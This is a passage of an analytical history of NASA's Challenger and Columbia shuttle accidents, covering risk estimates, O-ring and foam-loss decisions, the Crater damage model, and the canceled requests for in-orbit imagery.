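NASA officials had dismissed the record of earlier rockets because those rockets carried no crew. They wrote in a 1985 safety analysis that on a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also cited the high success rate of past crewed flights, even though they refused to calculate odds from past flights.

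The shuttle's own history was too short to support management's figure. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of failure on the next trial after a run of successes. It assumes that, before the first flight, every failure probability *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* safe flights, the values of *p* that make such a run likely count for more, and the chance that the next flight fails is

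∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

with both integrals taken from 0 to 1. For the 24 safe flights before Challenger, this gives 1/26, or about 3.8 percent. It would take 99,998 safe flights to bring the result down to 1 in 100,000, which is more than 4,000 years of flying at 24 flights a year.

Laplace's starting assumption is too pessimistic for a spacecraft that engineers had spent years testing, so 1 in 26 is too high an estimate of the shuttle's risk. But the same point holds without that assumption. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been almost 100 percent. The safe flights were thus nearly as likely under the engineers' figure as under management's. Management's confidence must have come from something else, presumably trust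 in the engineering, and many of the engineers did not share that confidence. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about one in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure without choosing between them. NASA may have wanted to keep its funding by assuring the government that the agency was perfect, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

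### Russian roulette and cracked blades

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Rogers Commission used the comparison in its findings and concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

The Russian roulette analogy is incomplete because a burned O-ring, unlike an empty chamber, was new evidence about the risk. Feynman addressed this when he criticized the "safety factor of three" that officials had claimed for the eroded rings. He compared them to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without its beams cracking. If that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Without understanding why the O-rings eroded, nobody could be confident that the next erosion would not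 be three times as deep.

He then looked at the main engines to see whether the boosters were an exception. NASA seemed to have started with a civil aviation rule that required two sample engines to run for twice the certified time without failure. It later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Inspectors then found cracks in turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the limit.

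This removed the factor of two. It also set the limit at the running time when inspectors had found a crack, although the crack could have formed at any time after the last clean inspection, at 1,100 seconds. Defenders of the limit cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Feynman replied that two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, the program stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman granted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this well enough.

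By contrast, Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in the software for the shuttle's flight computers. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers treated any error it found as serious. Such a decline was therefore not inevitable at NASA, although software was also easier to test. A program could fail repeatedly in a simulator, whereas a realistic test of a booster joint required firing a motor.

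### How success changes the odds

Laplace's rule treats the risk as the same on every flight. In *Challenger* (1988), a paper in a management journal, William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that success itself had made the shuttle more dangerous. Repeated successes and gradual acclimatization change how likely decision-makers think another success is. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, then keep adjusting the system as they learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken called this "fine-tuning" and argued that it lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious fails.

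Feynman had found an example in the software group, where managers had recently suggested cutting back expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. But the tests were one reason the software had such a good record. If managers remove a safeguard because of 24 safe flights, those flights are no longer a good guide to the risk of the next one.

This theory is hard to test on Challenger alone, a case people study because it ended in disaster. Managers also sometimes restored a margin without waiting for a disaster, as Mulloy did when he delayed a launch after STS-8.

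### Vaughan's account

Like many readers of the commission's report, Vaughan began her research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* suspecting that managers under pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. She came to think that they had mostly followed the rules. Waivers, for example, sounded like violations to outsiders, but NASA's own rules provided for them. She concluded that following the rules had led to the disaster.

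Her explanation centers on a sequence that the engineers and managers responsible for the joint repeated. After a test or flight produced a signal of possible danger, they officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. NASA and Thiokol went through these steps with the erosion on 41-B before flying 41-C.

Each acceptance became the starting point for the next, as when the Level I entry on 51-C relied on the 41-C review. Engineers and managers looked at data each time and changed their last decision only slightly, but over four years they went from a design that allowed no hot gas on the rings to one in which the backup seal could burn.

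Vaughan argued that engineers as well as managers took part in this process. Roger Boisjoly's testimony to the commission supports her. He called the secondary ring's ability to seal early in ignition "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", and by normal circumstances he meant conditions within the range of past flights. He had come to accept flights within that range, even though some had damaged the O-rings.

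She also warned against hindsight. After the accident, the warnings seem to form an obvious pattern, but the people involved saw them one at a time. Some signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Others were weak, such as the cold before 51-C, which managers had reason to think would not return soon. By late 1985, erosion occurred so often that it had become routine.

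Vaughan used two further ideas to explain why nobody broke the pattern. The *culture of production* was the set of assumptions that people at NASA and Thiokol took for granted. They had inherited a demand for hard numbers from the Apollo years. They had learned from tight budgets to treat cost and schedule as part of the job, and from bureaucracy to consider a decision sound if it had gone through proper procedures. The demand for numbers worked against Boisjoly on the night before the launch. In Vaughan's reading, the managers who challenged him were applying a standard that engineers also believed in.

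The other idea, *structural secrecy*, explains why people higher up did not correct the group. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes it as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. In Vaughan's account, specialists divided up the work, each level condensed what it received, and senior officials depended on the judgment of the people they were supposed to check, so structural secrecy did not require anyone to hide anything. Even a full set of charts would not have given a Headquarters official the background to dispute them. The Columbia board later adopted much of this analysis.

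### Power and rules

Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his theory that some complex technologies make accidents inevitable, objected in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had explained the disaster by culture instead of power. An engineer whose boss overrules him may still not see the danger as normal.

The best evidence for Perrow's explanation comes from the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had not accepted the risk of a cold launch, and their managers decided without them. The Rogers Commission concluded that those managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The House committee also concluded that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and costs ahead of flight safety.

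Vaughan accepted that there was pressure, but she thought it worked mainly by shaping what people saw as reasonable, not through a conscious trade of safety for money. The commission's evidence gives her some support, since it found that neither Thiokol's management nor the Marshall project managers seemed to believe the O-ring risk was critical. They also had nothing to gain from losing a shuttle. Her explanation fits the slow acceptance of erosion in 1984 and 1985, when engineers signed the same recommendations as managers. Perrow's explanation fits the evening before the launch better, because by then engineers and managers disagreed openly and only the managers had the authority to decide.

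Her claim that people followed the rules is easier to dispute. The House committee found that Challenger's Flight Readiness Review had followed established procedure. But it also found that Stanley Reinartz, the head of Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, may have violated NASA policy by not reporting the teleconference to Moore. No one had told Level II about the 1985 launch constraint either, although the rules required it.

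A defender of Vaughan could reply that officials disagreed about which rules applied, and that Mulloy and Reinartz sincerely considered the cold a Level III matter. That is plausible, but the claim then becomes that they followed the rules as people at Marshall had come to understand them, and that understanding may have drifted from the written rules.

### Whether the warning arrived

The Rogers Commission and the House committee were partly explaining different decisions. The decision to keep flying through 1985 was mainly a failure of judgment. Even the Rogers Commission thought Headquarters had learned enough from the August 1985 briefing to require corrective action. Better reporting would have helped little if the recipients already had the main facts and considered them acceptable.

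The evidence that warnings were not passed up is much stronger for the decision to launch in the cold. Aldrich and Moore never heard the recommendation against launching, so they could not have misjudged it.

Vaughan's work makes it harder to separate the failure of communication from the failure of judgment. When warnings about the O-rings reached Headquarters, they usually came with a conclusion that flying was safe. An official who agreed was using his own judgment, but also relying on that of the people who had selected the facts. The House committee could count such a warning as delivered, and the Rogers Commission could still say that its seriousness had not been conveyed.

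We cannot know what Aldrich would have done with the missing information, but his decision to launch despite Rockwell's concern about the ice offers a comparison. The House committee rejected the Rogers Commission's view that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous. It found that Rockwell and the ice team had properly conveyed that they could not predict how the ice would behave after ignition, and it called Aldrich's decision imprudent. If the committee was right, a clear warning could reach the program manager and still fail to stop a launch. However, Rockwell never said "no-go", whereas Thiokol had at first recommended against launching, and Aldrich never got the chance to respond to that recommendation.

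## Foam loss, 1981–2002: from forbidden debris to routine repair

While NASA and Thiokol were learning to accept burned O-rings, the shuttle program was also getting used to debris hitting the orbiter, which its design rules prohibited. Under the original specification, only insulation that wore away normally in the heat could come off the critical zone of the external tank, on the pad or during ascent. Across the whole shuttle, designers also had to prevent any debris that would endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission, or "adversely impact turnaround operations", the work of preparing an orbiter for its next flight. Even debris that only caused extra repairs therefore broke the rules.

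Because designers expected only tiny particles to reach the orbiter, they required its heat shield to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped from an inch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said some parts were so soft that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark.

On the first flight, in April 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known about the "debris shower" in advance, they would have had a hard time clearing the shuttle to fly. Five years later, Arnold Aldrich described foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off four or five tanks, and one orbiter had returned with significant damage. His staff had then discussed with the contractor how much damage would be acceptable.

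The board found usable pictures for 79 of the shuttle's 113 flights, and 65 of those flights showed foam loss. For most of the other flights, it inferred foam loss from dents in the tiles. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

The engineers responsible for the tank knew that foam loss could be dangerous. At a hearing described in *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* (Harwood, 2003), an investigator asked Lee Foster of Marshall whether he had ever thought a piece of foam could severely damage the shuttle. "The answer is yes," Foster said. But he also described the program's requirement as a ban on debris "that is harmful to the orbiter", which he called "very subjective", and said the program had judged everything so far to be a maintenance item.

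### Seven losses from one ramp

The foam bipod ramps near the orbiter's nose shed some of the largest pieces. All the known losses came from the left ramp.

| Flight | Foam missing from the left ramp | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 18, 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-flight anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, Jan. 9, 1990 | The edge of a 28-inch hole in the neighboring foam | In-flight anomaly, closed with vent holes in the foam |
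| STS-50, June 25, 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Two in-flight anomalies, closed for different reasons |
| STS-52, Oct. 22, 1992 | An 8-by-4-inch corner | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, Mar. 4, 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112, Oct. 7, 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action" for the tank project |
| STS-107, Jan. 16, 2003 | The piece that struck Columbia | In-flight anomaly |

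The left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights for which the board had good enough pictures, a rate of about 10 percent. NASA had not known this. The Washington Times (2003) reported in May that a week before investigators announced at least seven losses, the agency's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had put the number at four.

Five of the seven losses happened on Columbia's flights. The board's explanation was that Columbia's flights were photographed more often. NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but from fewer than half of Discovery's. This explains only part of the difference, because among flights with pictures, the ramp lost foam on five of Columbia's 26 and on two of the other orbiters' total of about 46. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so the remaining difference may be due to chance.

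Because the two losses went unnoticed, engineers believed that no foam had come off this area for ten years before STS-112, as Fox News reported from the same round of hearings. They had also changed the foam in that time, and they concluded they had solved the problem.

### What each label removed

When NASA declared the foam loss on STS-7 an in-flight anomaly, a specific organization had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the crew or vehicle. The orbiter project closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles the foam had damaged. The board found nothing in the papers for the next readiness review about correcting the cause of the foam loss.

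The worst debris damage before Columbia's last flight came from booster insulation rather than foam. On STS-27R, in December 1988, material from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis, left 707 dents and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the mission's commander, Robert Gibson, thought that without it the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA closed the anomaly because it was changing to a better material. Its own investigators recommended that the program look for design changes to eliminate sources of debris.

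In 1990, NASA began to call foam damage a "turnaround issue". The board's narrative dates the first use to the STS-36 review early that year, but its list of flights dates it to STS-35 in December. Managers then had to ask only whether technicians could repair the tiles in time, not whether the next piece of foam might destroy an orbiter. The tank project closed the anomaly from STS-35 as "not a safety-of-flight concern", reasoning that damage to the heat shield had not increased, although inspectors had found more damage than average. That label was meant for threats that engineers understood and that posed no danger to crew or vehicle, so nobody had to justify taking a risk once it was applied.

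The bipod foam lost on STS-50 in 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The Integration Office at Johnson, which dealt with hazards that one part of the shuttle posed to another, closed its anomaly report as an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. The tank project at Marshall closed its own report as "not considered a flight or safety issue". These labels contradict each other, because an accepted risk is a real threat that the program has decided to live with. Accepting a risk removed the duty to eliminate its cause, but was by definition allowed only for circumstances unlikely to recur, so foam loss never qualified because it happened on most flights.

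NASA also stopped requiring that foam anomalies be resolved before the next launch. In March 1992, STS-45 became the first mission to fly before the program had closed the foam anomaly from the previous mission. It returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front edge of the right wing, the larger one 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA closed the gouge anomaly as "unexplained" but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel but did not establish their source.

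After two flights in 1993, the program closed foam anomalies partly on the grounds that they were "in-family", meaning that it had experienced, analyzed and understood the problem before. The program could rely on earlier analysis for an in-family event, but an "out-of-family" one called for a new investigation. This distinction mattered after STS-87 in November 1997, when Columbia came back with 109 dents larger than an inch. NASA classified the damage as out-of-family, and engineers traced the change to a new gas used to expand the foam. They tried corrections over nine flights, while the anomaly stayed open and foam kept coming off. The investigation was serious, but its goal was no longer to stop the shedding. The program closed the anomaly after STS-101, when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board noted was merely the usual level.

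NASA also never established why foam came off. Its engineers had drilled vent holes to release trapped gas, but tests after the Columbia accident indicated that the mechanisms they had considered a prime cause could not operate during fueling or launch.

In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000. Debris accounted for about 40 percent of that risk, or one flight in 2,500. They also found that 15 percent of the tiled area carried about 85 percent of the risk, so NASA could see where protection would help most. Their estimate covered only the tiles, not the carbon panels on the wings. NASA praised the work two years later, but the board thought the agency had not made full use of it.

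### An action instead of an anomaly

On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, ground cameras recorded an object falling from the tank and hitting the ring that attached the tank to one of the boosters. The object missed the orbiter, but it tore a hole about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation and dented the cover of an electronics box. The crew's photographs of the discarded tank showed that 240 cubic inches of foam had come off the left bipod ramp.

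The engineers who analyzed launch pictures recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly. The Program Requirements Control Board declined, although NASA had treated every earlier bipod loss it knew of as an anomaly. The board's chairman, shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. Linda Ham, who would lead the Mission Management Team during Columbia's last flight, attended the meeting.

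The answer was due on December 5, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for November 10. The date then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, which allowed two shuttles to fly before anyone had to explain the loss. At the board's rate of 10 percent per flight, the chance of losing more bipod foam on at least one of them was

1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.

Program rules did not require managers to discuss an open action at a readiness review, and the board found no discussion of the STS-112 loss in the review documents for STS-107.

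James Halsell, an astronaut who had overseen launch preparations at Kennedy, defended the decision at the hearings. NASA had already accepted the hazard of foam hitting another part of the shuttle. According to Harwood, Halsell said the STS-112 foam loss had not moved this hazard "up and to the right" on the risk matrix, a chart of how likely and how severe a danger is. Fox News reported that he also said calling the loss an anomaly "would have made no difference", because engineers already had orders to study and fix it.

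He had precedent, since shuttles had flown with foam anomalies open in 1992 and after STS-87. But an anomaly would have put the foam on the agenda of Columbia's readiness review. The argument from the risk matrix was also flawed, because NASA had already accepted foam loss as a hazard, so another loss of the same kind could hardly make the risk look worse, however often it happened.

### The review for STS-113

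The tank project had not finished its analysis when its manager, Jerry Smelser, briefed the STS-113 readiness review on October 31. In two slides, he stated that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue and that NASA had documented only three significant bipod losses on more than 100 tanks. To justify flying, he said that neither the design nor the process had changed, that people with over 20 years' experience had done the work, and that the probability of another loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". He concluded that the tank was safe, with "no added risk".

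The board found that the ramp's design had in fact changed, starting with the 76th tank. The remaining points were reasons to expect the same result as before, including foam loss. The slides also described the application process as validated, but Neil Otte, a NASA tank engineer, later told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the agency "did not have a real understanding of the process".

The safety office at Headquarters estimated a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area again. It had looked at 61 flights, which did not include the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50, and had treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam. One loss in 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which would explain the 99 percent estimate. If the office had counted the four losses NASA knew about against the 71 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, it would have estimated a 5.6 percent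 chance of a loss.

Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety at Headquarters, questioned the tank project's reasoning and the program's hazard report, which called debris an accepted risk. Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson, later wrote that the project had been "severely wire brushed" for its wording and that O'Connor had asked for a hazard assessment. The participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new wording acknowledged the danger, but STS-113 flew with the same foam and nobody updated the hazard report. NASA had a procedure for revising a hazard analysis after a design change, but not after an anomaly.

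Ham and Dittemore attended this review, and neither challenged the reasoning. On January 21, 2003, after foam had struck Columbia, Ham reread the slides and wrote to Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". He answered that it was "worth looking at again". After the accident, several managers said they had made a serious error in accepting the rationale, but Ham reached her judgment while Columbia was still in orbit, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. According to the board, her main concern was justifying the next launch, STS-114.

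### The countdown to Node 2

NASA had reasons to keep launching. The International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and the agency had promised the White House and Congress that a shuttle would deliver a section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. Meeting the deadline would take ten launches in less than 16 months. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew that would exceed its 180-day limit if the flight slipped beyond early December.

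By December 2002, managers expected Node 2 to be one to two months late, even with work over the holidays and a third shift, but they kept the target date. Senior managers denied undue pressure. Many employees disagreed, and the board agreed with the employees.

The board was less consistent about the effect of schedule pressure. It wrote that the environment had "unquestionably affected Columbia", but found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions such as the one on STS-112. It cited no document or witness showing that a manager rejected the anomaly label to protect the Node 2 date. The timing fits that explanation, but managers were still willing to stop flying for something they considered dangerous. That summer NASA had grounded the whole fleet over technical problems found on Discovery, even though this used up the remaining schedule margin. Managers had also begun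 calling foam a turnaround issue more than ten years before the Node 2 plan existed, so the deadline can at most have discouraged them from reconsidering.

### The safeguards after Challenger

After Challenger, NASA moved management of the shuttle program to Headquarters and set up a safety office there. The Rogers Commission had wanted this office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) notes that NASA never granted that authority, and that each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

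The readiness reviews had also become stricter. William Readdy, a senior NASA official, told SpaceRef that before Challenger people had held the review by telephone, with informal attendance and no record. Now they met in person, NASA recorded the proceedings, and O'Connor co-chaired them. Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia board, asked Halsell whether the meeting had become a "sign off formality", since lower levels settled most problems beforehand. Halsell answered that people did that work because they expected to face senior managers. For STS-112, however, the program set the deadline for the work after the meeting.

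The safety staff, who could have questioned the foam statistics, supplied the most misleading one at the STS-113 review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that the staff frequently accepted critical risks without "qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had the tools for a better assessment.

According to hearing transcripts published by NASA, Wallace also asked Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy, whether so many checks might lead people to assume that a problem "will get caught somewhere". Bridges replied that the process depended on people of high integrity who did not hand work on unless it was right. As evidence that it worked, he cited more than 100 safe flights, the same record Smelser had used to argue that the foam was harmless.

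## Columbia's last flight: the image requests and the debris briefing

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, three months after managers had declined to treat the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly. NASA's photo analysts reviewed the launch video that day and saw nothing wrong. But a large piece of debris had come from the left bipod area and hit the left wing. Engineers at Marshall found the strike at 9:30 the next morning, and within an hour their colleagues at Kennedy had spotted it on sharper film.

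No camera had a clear view of the impact. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, five camera sites were supposed to track the shuttle until it was out of view. Two did not capture the strike, and a third had lost the shuttle by then. The fourth was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and the fifth showed only the top of the wing.

The analysts had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in the ascent. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, who managed launch integration at Kennedy, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The Defense Department had equipment on the ground and in space that could take them. Hale, who held a Top Secret clearance and knew the procedure from his years as a flight director, agreed to look into it.

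Others were already less worried. That afternoon Michael Stoner of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, wrote in an e-mail that the reinforced carbon-carbon on the wing's edge was "extremely resilient to impact type damage" and that an orbiter could survive one re-entry even if something had penetrated the carbon. By 4:28 p.m. a manager in the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight, had logged the carbon's toughness as a main reason for the low concern. Nobody had yet calculated the damage, and the contractors would wait until after the holiday weekend.

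United Space Alliance classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside earlier experience. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to study it. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shielding, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and program managers in charge. Instead, managers gave it a deadline of January 24 and no other guidance.

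### Outside the test data

Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They made two estimates of the debris's size from the film, 20 by 20 by 2 inches and 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They calculated that it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second and an angle of less than 20 degrees. The board later called these estimates remarkably accurate.

To turn them into damage, the engineers used Crater, a formula that began as a way to predict the pits that tiny meteoroids would make in Apollo spacecraft. Engineers had adapted it for the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth of penetration *p* as

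*p* = 0.0195 · *d* · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *ρ*^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *T*^(1/6)).

Here *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the projectile's length, diameter and density. *V* is its speed perpendicular to the tile, *V*₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 came from fitting the formula to tests. For projectiles of the same shape, material and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

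The tests behind the formula used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. The larger of Boeing's two estimates came to

20 × 16 × 6 = 1,920 cubic inches,

or 640 times the largest test piece. The board's own best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. The density, speed and proportions of the foam all fell within Crater's limits, but the diameter did not. Crater was valid up to 2 inches, and the engineers entered 6.

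NASA normally used the Crater program to judge whether ice falling from the tank would threaten a launch, and had never used it for a shuttle already in orbit. The engineer who ran it was formally trained but had used it only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in Huntington Beach, California. Boeing had just moved the work from them to Houston, and this was the first mission without their direct involvement.

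Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, this meant that hot gas could reach the aluminum underneath during re-entry. The team discounted the result for two reasons. Crater had overestimated damage in the tests with small pieces, so engineers considered it "conservative". It also did not account for the denser, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

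The argument about the dense layer had a physical basis, although nobody had tested whether the layer would stop a piece this big. The other argument was weaker because the tests showed which way Crater erred for pieces of 3 cubic inches, and it might not err in the same direction for a piece several hundred times that size. The board wrote that Crater's precision was unknown outside the validated limits.

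For the carbon panels, the analysts had a similar formula based on tests with small pieces of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. A separate study of the debris's possible paths produced 15 possible strikes, only one of them on the carbon, at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. But the speed perpendicular to the surface is about 38 percent higher at 21 degrees than at 15, and the analysts had no foam tests to show that the lower density offset the difference. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the reasoning. The team did no further analysis of the carbon and concentrated on the tiles.

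### Three requests for pictures

On Sunday, January 19, Rocha e-mailed a manager in Johnson's Engineering Directorate to ask whether anyone had asked the crew to inspect the wing. He got no answer. The wing's first 11 carbon panels were not visible from the cabin windows and Columbia carried no robot arm, so an astronaut would have had to make a spacewalk to see the damage.

The debris team met informally on Monday and agreed that it needed pictures. The same morning, a manager logged that the debris looked similar in size to the piece lost on STS-112. That piece had hit a booster, not a wing, but the comparison began to make the strike seem familiar.

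The Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, first discussed the strike on Tuesday. NASA's rules called for daily meetings during a flight, but the team had not met since Friday. It dealt first with the shuttle's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Don McCormack, head of the Mission Evaluation Room, then reported that engineers were studying the damage and what could be done about it. Ham replied that there was not much anyone could do, so it was "not really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in whether the reasons for flying after STS-112 had been good, because that mattered for the next launch.

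In the excerpts in Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003), Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration at Johnson, pointed out that Columbia's foam had come off later in the ascent than STS-112's, and at a higher speed. Ham acknowledged that this would make the strike worse, but the team did not pursue the point.

Two more requests for pictures followed that day:

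| Who asked | Whom they asked | How people described the request | What happened on January 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, for the photo analysts, January 17 | Wayne Hale, who called a Defense Department representative five days later | "Information gathering" | NASA canceled it |
| Bob White of United Space Alliance, for employees on the debris team, January 21 | Lambert Austin, who called a Defense Department support office | Austin said he was only gathering information; the officer recorded a request for photographs | NASA canceled it |
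| Rodney Rocha, for the whole debris team, January 21 | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson | "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" | Shack told Rocha that the orbiter project was not asking for pictures |

Rocha wrote after a two-hour meeting in which every team member had supported the request. He explained that without better pictures, the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow the range. He asked that the head of engineering at Johnson approach Ralph Roe, who ran the shuttle's vehicle engineering office, or program manager Ron Dittemore.

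The team had chosen this route because no one from mission management was taking part in its work, and its members felt more comfortable with their own superiors. Requests normally went through the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team to the flight dynamics officer in Mission Control. Because the engineers bypassed that process, their request looked like something their department wanted rather than something the mission needed.

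### Ninety minutes

Hale acted on Page's request on Wednesday morning, January 22. He telephoned a representative who was not the official contact, but within an hour the request had reached U.S. Strategic Command, where staff began identifying equipment that could photograph Columbia. Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, who represented Mission Operations on the management team, to have the flight dynamics officer make an official request, and Engelauf started to arrange it.

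Austin then told Ham what he and Hale had done. The board reconstructed what probably happened next. Ham asked Austin who wanted the pictures, and he mentioned his conversation with White about the debris team's concerns. She called Roe, as well as a senior manager at United Space Alliance and the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room, to ask whether there was a "requirement" for pictures. She also asked Engelauf. All four said they knew of none.

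None of these people was on the team analyzing the strike, and Ham did not ask anyone who was. At 8:30 a.m., 90 minutes after the military had begun its preparations, a NASA liaison officer called them off, saying that NASA had found its own resources. The board found other reasons in someone's personal notes, which recorded Ham as saying that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it" and that the program did not want to spend the resources. She was also concerned that turning the shuttle to show its wing would interrupt the science experiments.

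Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough to help. Earlier ones had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military could now do, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to learn.

About an hour after the cancellation, Ham e-mailed Austin and Roe to ask whether they could say that foam was never dense enough to cause dangerous damage. Roe forwarded the question to Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers trusted on the heat shield. Schomburg answered no and wrote that a large enough piece hitting one of 200 to 400 critical tiles could lead to a hole burning through the skin and destroy the vehicle, but he expected only a gouge across two or three tiles. Austin also began his reply with "NO". He listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas and noted that nobody could verify the size and location of the debris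 until the shuttle landed.

This exchange weakens the explanation that managers never learned foam could be dangerous, because two of their own advisers had said so in writing by that afternoon. But Schomburg had also predicted minor damage, and neither he nor the managers paid much attention to the fact that his expertise was in tiles, not carbon panels.

### A mandatory need

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory". She put the subject on the agenda for the debris team's meeting that afternoon. When the board later asked the team's members what "mandatory" meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but could not name a rule that made it mandatory.

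Columbia's engineers needed pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for evidence on the eve of the Challenger launch. The missing evidence would have been much easier to get for Columbia, since NASA would only have had to turn the shuttle and let the military try to photograph it.

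The team's engineers also mistook Ham's refusal for a direct and final answer to Rocha's e-mail. Her decision was to stop the calls that Hale and Austin had made.

After the meeting, Rocha read Shack's message that the orbiter project was not asking for outside help. He phoned Shack and sent several e-mails with questions. In another e-mail, which he did not send, he called the decision the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". He wrote that several missing tiles at a critical spot, such as the door over the landing gear, could be gravely hazardous. He also wrote that the team might not reach a confident answer even with pictures, but certainly would not without them. He recalled the posters around NASA that told employees to speak up if something was not safe, and added, "Yes, it's that serious."

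Rocha printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management's judgment. The message was stronger than anything he had sent, but he had already given his managers its main technical point that morning, that the uncertainty would remain without pictures. What he sent that morning also named the carbon panels, while the unsent message was about tiles.

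Rocha had another chance on Thursday, when Barbara Conte of Mission Operations offered to pursue the request through her own directorate. That directorate included the flight dynamics officer, the person authorized to make the request. Rocha declined because he thought program managers would still have to agree, and he had no new data to persuade them. Conte and a colleague raised his concern with flight director LeRoy Cain anyway. Cain checked with Engelauf and wrote to colleagues that the program had said no, adding, "I consider it to be a dead issue."

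The safety staff did not reopen the matter. On Wednesday, Michael Card, a safety manager at Headquarters, had called a counterpart at Johnson, who said he had been told the strike was "in-family". The previous Friday it had been officially labeled "out-of-family", and no new evidence about the wing had arrived in between. Card also called Bryan O'Connor, the agency's head of safety, who left the decision to shuttle management.

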